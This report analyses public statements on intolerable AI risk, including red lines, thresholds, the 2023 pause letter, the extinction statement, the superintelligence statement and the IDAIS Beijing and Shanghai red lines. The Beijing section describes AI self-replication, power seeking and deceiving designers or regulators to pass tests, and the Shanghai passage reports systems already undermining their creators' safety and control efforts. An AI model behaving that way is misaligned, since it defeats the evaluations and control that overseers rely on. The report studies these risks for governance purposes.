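# Public statements of intolerable AI risk and their effect on policy and developers

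## Red lines, risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Since 2023, scientists, former officials, campaign groups and AI companies have published statements that name things AI systems must never do, or levels of capability or risk that nobody should accept. These statements include open letters, pledges that companies made at government summits, and policies that companies wrote for themselves. They mostly address the same few dangers: engineered pandemics, attacks on computer systems that whole countries depend on, and AI that people can no longer control. The limits they set vary far more than the dangers, although people often call all of them "red lines". A treaty ban works differently from a company's promise to add safeguards, and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge whether anyone has broken them.

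Help with a biological weapon turns up as an example in most of these documents. Here it is in five forms, in simplified wording.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | The biological-weapon case |
|---|---|---|
| Use line | What people do with AI | Nobody may use an AI system to develop a biological weapon. |
| Behaviour line | What an AI system does or is able to do | An AI system must refuse to help with a biological weapon, whoever asks. |
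| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of harm | Releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than a stated amount. |
| Capability threshold | A model's level of ability | Once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, its developer must have safeguards in place before release. |
| Compute threshold | The amount of calculation used in training | A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train gets extra scrutiny, whatever it can do in biology. |

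### Lines on use and lines on behaviour

A red line is a limit on an AI system's behaviour or use that its proponents want to hold under all circumstances. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, define the term in almost the same words. Limits on use apply to people and institutions, while limits on behaviour apply to the system's design and so, in practice, to its developer. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, treats the red line on biological weapons as a limit on behaviour, requiring the system to refuse every request for help with such a weapon, even when a user tries a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get around its safety training.

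The distinction between use lines and behaviour lines matters mostly because of timing. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors point out that authorities would typically enforce a use line as they enforce other rules on human conduct, by punishing people afterwards, but for a behaviour line they can also set design requirements beforehand. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly notes that regulators can test a capability before release, but can act against a use only after misconduct or harm. Acting afterwards may be good enough for fraud, but not for a pathogen that has already caused an epidemic.

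Some red lines are hard to classify as uses or behaviours, though it usually helps to ask who would be in breach. The Global Call's organisers list mass surveillance as a use, while Russell and his co-authors list unauthorised surveillance by an AI system as a behaviour. The campaign also lists weapons of mass destruction under behaviours, though its wording prohibits *deploying* systems that facilitate them, which is something a company does.

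### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold marks how much of something is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts thresholds by what they measure.

Risk thresholds are defined directly in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have had them for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies had nothing comparable in 2024, although, as Koessler and colleagues note, they accept some level of risk with every release. A company might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon without having written that figure down.

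Biological attacks were possible before AI, so a threshold for them normally refers to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues want this added risk measured in absolute terms, since a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is harder. It could be a world without AI or one with the models that competitors already sell. If a company also counts the models it expects competitors to release, it can justify reckless behavior by saying that everyone else will be reckless too.

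Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do and serve as a proxy for risk. Developers set them out in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating what the company will do when a model reaches each threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology. A model reaches "High" when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar pair. The first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The second covers models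 that could take the place of specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from the world's top few hundred. All of these thresholds are claims about uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it.

Compute thresholds count the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the table comes from the European Union's AI Act. Compute is easy to measure and even to forecast before training starts, but it is a very poor predictor of whether a model can help someone grow anthrax. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

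### Principle against practicality

Risk is what everybody cares about, and Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for wanting to set a limit on it directly. With a risk threshold, a company cannot mistakenly set its limit on a harmless capability. The threshold puts cyberattacks and pandemics in the same units, so that a company does not spend heavily on one and neglect the other. And because the company states the threshold in advance, it has less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk a new model carries is acceptable.

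Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold requires an estimate of how much risk a model adds, and that estimate is the method's weak point. Invented figures show how the method works. Suppose that ten novices a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding without a model's help, and that society will accept at most 0.001 additional successes a year. A model that doubles each novice's chance adds exactly that much (10 × (0.0002 − 0.0001) = 0.001), so the capability threshold belongs at the point where a model doubles a novice's chance. A stronger model that raises the chance to one in 1,000 adds 0.009 successes a year, nine times the limit. Safeguards that keep nine of the ten novices from getting any help reduce that to 0.0009, just under the limit.

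If a hundred people try instead of ten, the same model with the same safeguards is again nine times over the limit. AI companies know what their models can do, but governments hold most of the intelligence on how many people might try and how capable they are. There are also few past incidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty makes this easy. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors evaluate each stage of an attack, from the idea through acquisition to release, so that no single assessor controls the total estimate.

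As a compromise, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because model evaluations are considerably less uncertain than risk estimates. They would give risk thresholds more weight if the estimates improved. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

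Capability thresholds seem easier to apply than risk thresholds, but only relatively. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds were still largely qualitative or capability-based. According to the paper, a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the correct danger but has no number that would let anyone enforce it consistently. The paper also stresses that a capability is a source of risk and not a risk in itself, because harm depends on who uses the model and against what defences. A developer can therefore measure a model's biology skills very carefully and still not know whether the threshold is set at a sensible level.

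### Bans and conditional limits

Most disputes about these statements turn on a different question: does the limit ever lift?

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons absolutely, however secure a state's laboratories are. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which are based on the premise that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed. At a meeting in London in December 2025, 76 experts discussed similar limits for AI. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), one limit that gathered support would forbid AI systems from giving any information that can help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

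A conditional limit stops applying once a developer meets its condition. Anthropic describes its own policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passes a certain level of biological capability, for example, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI can sell a model that reaches its High threshold if the model has adequate protections. Its Critical threshold is also conditional, because OpenAI promises to halt further development "until" it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The companies that pledged in Seoul in 2024 to name intolerable risks, meaning risks too high to accept, also included the qualifier "unless adequately mitigated".

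Even people who have thought hard about red lines and thresholds confuse the two. The Global Call's organisers define red lines as prohibitions under any circumstances, but they cite OpenAI's promise to halt "until" safeguards exist as an example of red lines already in operation. That promise is conditional, so it does not meet their definition.

One system can use both forms. British nuclear regulators consider the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by it, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. Between these two levels, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues describe how AI thresholds could be layered in the same way, with an upper tier for which no safeguard would be sufficient.

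*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, quotes a former researcher at a leading AI company who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". He was talking about AI that does AI research, but the remark also applies to biology. A ban is trustworthy because it requires no judgement about whether safeguards are good enough, so commercial pressure can't distort that judgement. But it also blocks useful work along with the harmful. A model that helps chemists find drugs may help someone else find toxins, and a ban on all information that *can* assist an attacker, read literally, would cover much of what a microbiology degree teaches.

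Conditional limits avoid that drawback, but the argument then shifts to the condition, including who decides whether the safeguards suffice. The developer can also rewrite the condition when it is close to being met. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. But a limit that depends on competitors is much weaker than one that depends only on safeguards. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it announced that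 it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity.

### What a working line needs

The Global Call's organisers want any treaty to be based on a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body. These provide the definition, the test and the decision-maker that any red line needs, whether in a treaty or a company policy, but a line also needs a penalty for crossing it.

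A red line against helping with biological weapons is hard to define. Russell and his co-authors admit that their line against advising on weapons of mass destruction is unclear, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The OECD post suggests marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a good standard for success, which is that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. However, one of the interviewed researchers observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it. A rule against printing the genomes of listed pathogens would be easy to check, but it would miss a model that helps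 an attacker with every other step.

The natural test for a capability threshold is an uplift study, which compares how far people get on a task with and without the model. A behaviour line requires much stronger evidence, because the developer has to show that no prompt will get the model to help with a prohibited task. According to the OECD post, developers of current language models probably cannot show this. Treaties also differ in whether they have a verification body. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not. Many of the experts in London warned that red lines without technical verification could end up purely symbolic.

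OpenAI's process for deciding on safeguards is typical of current arrangements. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Everyone involved works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Anthropic writes that third parties would ideally judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

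The consequences of crossing a red line are the least developed part of most proposals. The Future Society records one proposal in which governments would set the acceptable level of risk, licensed certifiers would check compliance, and companies that failed could lose their operating licences. A declaration alone cannot put such a system in place. David Manheim argues in a LessWrong comment that red lines are worth having only if they are backed by enforcement. He compares the present practice to reservoir managers moving the warning sign further down when the water gets too low.

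A statement with no test and no penalty could still matter if a legislature later wrote it into law or a company changed its plans because of it. An assessment of each statement, from the open letter of 2023 to the proposals of autumn 2026, therefore has to cover how it defines the limit, how a breach would be tested for, who would decide whether one had occurred and what would follow, as well as what governments and developers did after the statement was published.

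## Open letters that asked for a halt, 2023 and 2025

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works to steer technology away from large-scale risks. A one-sentence statement about extinction followed in May 2023, and a short call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Only the first of the three asked for an immediate halt, though people often describe them all as demands to stop AI. The second did not ask for a halt, and the third concerned systems that did not exist yet.

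### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all key actors. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

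Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and GPT-4's abilities varied by task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam but in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It was therefore unclear whether the pause would have covered a model that was better at programming and worse at law.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for a model's power. The document said most researchers consider this a good indicator, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not specify.

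A compute limit at GPT-4's level would have been hard to specify, because OpenAI had withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), an April brief for policymakers, had to use an outside estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels low-precision. Its figure for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, is 2.2 × 10²⁵, so whether the limit covered Turbo would have depended on a 5% difference between two rough estimates. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own checks.

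The limit applied to training, so someone had to judge whether a model would be too powerful before it existed. Compute could be used for this because it can be estimated in advance. OpenAI could do a little better, since shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used much smaller models to predict how well the finished model would predict text. But it also reported that some capabilities remained hard to forecast, and a safety limit is supposed to address those capabilities.

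The means to verify a pause were even further off, so a pause in 2023 would have relied on the companies' word. In its April brief, the Future of Life Institute proposed that governments monitor computing in data centres, that cloud companies and chip suppliers check who their large customers are, and that firmware in the chips alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. These measures would take much longer than six months to build. When the six months ended, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in a press release that the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI did not yet exist.

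### What the signatories expected

Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By 5 May it had 27,565. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had both advised on the text, signed, as did several research scientists at DeepMind. The institute's list of prominent signatories contains no head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The list at first included some people who had never signed, because the letter leaked before its release date and pranksters added their names.

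For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter and received 37 contributions. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Others wanted to give companies an excuse for caution, or to get regulators moving. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is some evidence that the letter's supporters did not expect anyone to carry out the pause.

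Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, said the same when the six months ended. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. In April, when the six months had barely begun, he had already told reporters that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation, according to China Daily (2023), which suggests he did not adopt this explanation only after the demand failed.

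### What the labs did during the six months

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter in mid-April at an MIT event. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he criticized it for "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it.

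OpenAI appeared to be doing what the institute had asked, although Altman presented this as the company's existing plan, offered no way to check it and did not say how long it would last. OpenAI was also still extending GPT-4 in ways that Altman said raised safety issues the letter had left out (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*).

Google is the clearer case. In May its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company's next model, Gemini, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version of the first Gemini took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice its figure for GPT-4. By the only measure the institute had offered, Google was very probably training a model that the letter had asked developers not to train during the proposed pause, and it faced no consequences.

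Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. It was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4. Musk broke no promise, since the six months were long over, but the release shows how little signing a letter addressed to "all AI labs" committed a signatory to.

When the period expired in September 2023, Aguirre complained in a statement from the Future of Life Institute (2023) that companies admitted the risks but would not say when or how a slowdown might happen. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and, if anything, had sped up.

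### The Statement on AI Risk

The leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed the next statement. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center avoided the institute's problem with false names by confirming signatories by email or personal contact.

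The one-sentence statement of May 2023 sets no threshold or deadline and asks nothing in particular of the companies whose heads signed it, so nobody can breach it. This was more or less intentional. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. The preamble, as given in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement should "open up discussion". By signing, the three chief executives publicly acknowledged that the advanced systems their companies were building could lead to extinction. Officials who took the idea seriously could then cite the industry itself.

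Changes in what the signatories' companies did are harder to find. Google continued training Gemini. That September, Anthropic published its first safety framework, which included the promise to pause, but the company was already worried about these risks and might well have published it without the statement.

### Citation and action in 2023

Governments and international bodies cited the two texts within days. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was first. Fox News reported that on 30 March UNESCO pointed to the call for a pause and urged countries to implement its recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Future of Life Institute counted this as a success and wrote that UNESCO had "leveraged" the letter. But UNESCO's member states had endorsed the recommendation in November 2021, so the agency was using the publicity to promote a text it already had.

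The best-documented response came from twelve members of the European Parliament, all working on the EU's AI legislation, who published their own letter in mid-April (The Hindu, *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI*). They rejected some of the institute's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). They also asked the European Commission's president and President Biden to convene a global summit.

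This comes closer to action than UNESCO's appeal, because these members could amend a bill. However, they were already working on it, and ChatGPT had given them a reason to think about foundation models even without the letter. They also did not propose a pause. At most, the letter led them to promise a milder measure sooner than they otherwise would have.

The summit did take place, though Britain hosted it. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration committing them to cooperate on safe and responsible AI development. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had earlier reposted the extinction statement with the comment that his government was "looking very carefully at this". That shows he had read the statement and wanted people to know it, but not whether he would have held the summit without it. When he reposted it, the pause letter and the European lawmakers had already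 been pushing in the same direction for weeks.

Some of the pause letter's influence may have come through people who signed it. The investor Ian Hogarth signed, and by the summer of 2023 he was chairing the British government's taskforce on foundation models. One of the officials closest to the subject had therefore publicly backed a halt, although his signature didn't get him the post.

Tegmark credited the letter with making politicians comfortable enough to ask questions, and he mentioned hearings in the US Senate. Asked about the extinction statement, the White House press secretary replied in general terms that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. Biden's executive order later that year directed developers to share safety test results with the government. On the letter's anniversary, Aguirre listed the order, Bletchley and the EU's AI Act as things that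 had happened "at the same time" as the companies sped up. He did not claim that the letter had caused them. None of the three stopped a training run. A later section covers opinion experiments on warnings of extinction.

### The objections of 2023

The most common complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, was among those who called the pause letter sensationalist and said it promoted science fiction over present problems. The Future of Life Institute answered that discrimination, misinformation and job losses also deserved attention, that the concerns were "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported regulation of present harms. The letter's first footnote cites a paper that Gebru co-wrote. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered the same objection in May by saying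 that societies can manage several risks at once.

These replies are right that nobody has to choose between the two worries. But the critics' complaint was about attention, which is limited, and neither organisation showed that biased software was still getting as much of it as before the headlines.

Critics of the May statement distrusted its corporate signatories more than its content. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, since a product that could end the world would seem impressive. Others saw early signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from people who had invested billions in the companies creating it.

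Regulatory capture does not explain the whole list of signatories well. Most of the professors who signed had no model to sell, and the sentence they signed proposed no regulation, which makes it a poor tool for capture. The explanation is more plausible for the chief executives, who gave up nothing by signing and kept building models. Even so, their motive has no bearing on whether they were correct about the risk.

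Some critics of the pause letter made a more practical objection, that no one could make a pause happen. Bill Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling. Other critics worried that rival countries would catch up. The institute replied that only a handful of companies could train such models, and that six months was too short for anyone else to overtake them. It also argued that those companies might privately welcome a pause that bound all of them, and cited the biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until they could agree on rules.

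The precedent is real, but the biologists were not competing to bring products to market. The institute's argument about rivals depends on the pause being short, but its own staff conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They never explained what should happen when the pause ended. Unlike the critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, argued that the institute should have asked for an indefinite halt.

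### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the institute dropped the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

1. there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. there is "strong public buy-in".

This limit is conditional, but the condition is very demanding. Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounted to requiring adequate safety measures. Still, the institute itself calls it a "prohibition", and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build.

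The statement is vague about what it would prohibit. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, requires only "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was mediocre at negotiation could meet the announcement's definition but not the preamble's. The institute named no test for either definition and no body to decide whether a system met it. Because the prohibition covers development, someone would have to judge a system before it existed, as with the 2023 letter, but without GPT-4 as a point of comparison.

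The institute released a US poll with the statement. In it, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark cited the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since people can dislike the status quo for many reasons. The 64% is a fairer measure, and it suggests that the second condition was far from met.

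The signatories were much more varied than in 2023. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak signed again, joined by the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, and evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among the notable signatories the institute announced.

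No leading developer adopted the prohibition in the months that followed. The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic, covered in a later section, came in 2026. Congressman Don Beyer signed the statement, but Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissed it as a "Stop AI" letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that if superintelligence was not coming soon, as Krishnan believed, the prohibition would barely affect current work. Mowshowitz signed the statement but had come to regret welcoming the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that opponents had used that letter for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

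The most substantial criticism came from Dean Ball, who had recently left a White House post on AI policy. He argued that the statement was pleasant to sign only because it left out enforcement. Stopping everyone from building superintelligence would require a global body with enormous power, which he considered a danger in itself. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people have to establish that they share a goal before they can work out a plan. Tegmark added that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to police. He was right, because an inspector can see a child in a factory but has no comparable way to recognise a training run that will produce superintelligence.

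Ball also objected to the first condition. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that ruled out superintelligence forever, but he did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball. The difficulty is real, because scientists would probably have to study systems close to the forbidden level before they could agree that such systems were controllable, and the statement does not distinguish studying them from developing them. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would have accepted reducing the risk to a tolerable level, which the statement does not specify.

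## The Beijing red lines of 2024

The Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop short of a certain level of ability, but it did not list things that an AI system must never do. Chinese and Western scientists wrote such a list in March 2024, at a two-day meeting in Beijing. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang had started the previous October. The short text they signed, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains five red lines:

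- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
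- Deception: no system should be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying signed, as did Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists no Beijing signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although the heads of all three had signed the extinction statement ten months earlier. On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting was private, and the organisers' description of it does not commit anyone to anything.

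### What the wording covers

All five are behaviour lines, but they restrict different things. The lines on replication, cyberattack and deception restrict ability, so a system breaches them if it can do the thing, even if it never does. The power-seeking line restricts conduct, so a system breaches it only by acting. A laboratory test can therefore reveal a breach of the replication line before any harm occurs, while a breach of the power-seeking line can be detected only once a system has started to seek power. The weapons line mostly concerns what other people can do with a system's help.

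The phrase "explicit human approval and assistance" is less precise than it looks. Suppose a researcher tells an AI agent to install a second copy of itself on a server, and the agent does so without help. Read literally, the agent has crossed the line, because it had approval but showed that it can copy itself without assistance. If the purpose of the line is to keep people in charge, however, the copying is consistent with that purpose. The scientists also left open how specific the approval must be. A developer who approves a month of automated research with one click has arguably approved every model that the project trains, including new systems "of similar or greater abilities," whose creation the Beijing text counts as replication.

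The word "unduly" is a bigger problem because it requires a standard for how much influence is acceptable. For example, an agent that makes money managing a fund gains influence over markets, as its owners wanted. No test can separate acceptable from undue influence until someone writes that standard.

"Substantially" gives no baseline or number for measuring uplift. The weapons line refers to *designing* weapons, but much of the worry about biology is about growing or releasing pathogens that already exist. The reference to the two conventions may have been meant to close that gap, but those treaties bind states, and an AI system has no obligations under them to violate. A generous reading is that AI must not help with anything the conventions prohibit.

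The cyberattack red line is the closest to being measurable, since insurers and courts routinely put figures on financial losses, but it sets no threshold for how large the loss must be. "Autonomously" is also a matter of degree. For example, a criminal might choose the target and leave the rest to an AI agent.

The red line on deception protects the tests for all the others. Deception is very hard to test for, because a system that reliably misleads its examiners will pass. An examiner cannot tell from a passing result alone whether the system is honest or has misled them.

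### Who would test, decide and punish

The Beijing scientists offered more than the Future of Life Institute had on the rest of the four-part check. They proposed that developers use "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" to show that a system will not cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Each country's rules would undergo an international audit, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

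On paper, the penalty falls on a country with weak rules, and only indirectly on a developer that crosses a line. For it to work, governments would have to shut out a major trading partner on the basis of an audit that nobody had yet designed. The scientists acknowledged that the tests were also missing, and urged researchers to develop them before there was a meaningful risk of crossing a line.

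The scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 to work on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that developers demonstrate to a national authority that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. The developer of a highly capable model would submit a safety case, which the statement describes as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The scientists also introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Once a model passed such a threshold, a state could require independent experts to approve its safety case before any further training.

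This gives the lines a plausible decision-maker. But the scientists did not revise the lines, and it is hard to imagine a quantitative case that a system will not "unduly" gain influence.

Zhang, one of the founders, said in Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. The organisers quote him in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He may well be right, since he knows Chinese policy circles far better than most signatories, but in the quoted remark he doesn't name any policy that changed.

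The statement from the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, expressed more alarm. As Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out, earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed the risks in the future, but the signatories now wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for "verifiable" global red lines on actions AI must never take.

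Both changes respond to weaknesses in the Beijing text. An action can leave traces in a log, while an examiner has to elicit an ability from a system that may be hiding it. But a limit that covers only actions gives a later warning, because a model that can copy itself across the internet doesn't cross the limit until it does so. Two months after Shanghai, the Global Call for AI Red Lines reused several of the Beijing lines.

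### Yellow lines in Shanghai

The Beijing lines most clearly influenced the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. In July 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law" and suggested both red lines and yellow warning lines for AI. Two of the laboratory's scientists, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, then signed the Venice statement, which included early-warning thresholds. It is unclear who borrowed the warning idea from whom.

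That December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) set out the scheme on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Yang and colleagues argue that the two should rise together along the diagonal. Red lines are in the corner where capability far exceeds safety. The paper cites the IDAIS list for its red lines and defines a yellow line as a signal that a system is getting close to one.

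The laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, turned this into a full risk framework in July 2025. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can deploy a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers must suspend development or deployment of a red-zone model "until risks are adequately mitigated", according to the laboratory's companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

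That last condition changes the meaning of "red line". In Beijing the scientists had proposed things that no AI system should be able to do, but in Shanghai a red line became a conditional limit, close to the capability thresholds in American companies' safety frameworks. The report covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and adds persuasion and collusion between agents. It no longer treats power seeking as a separate category, perhaps because nobody knew how to measure it.

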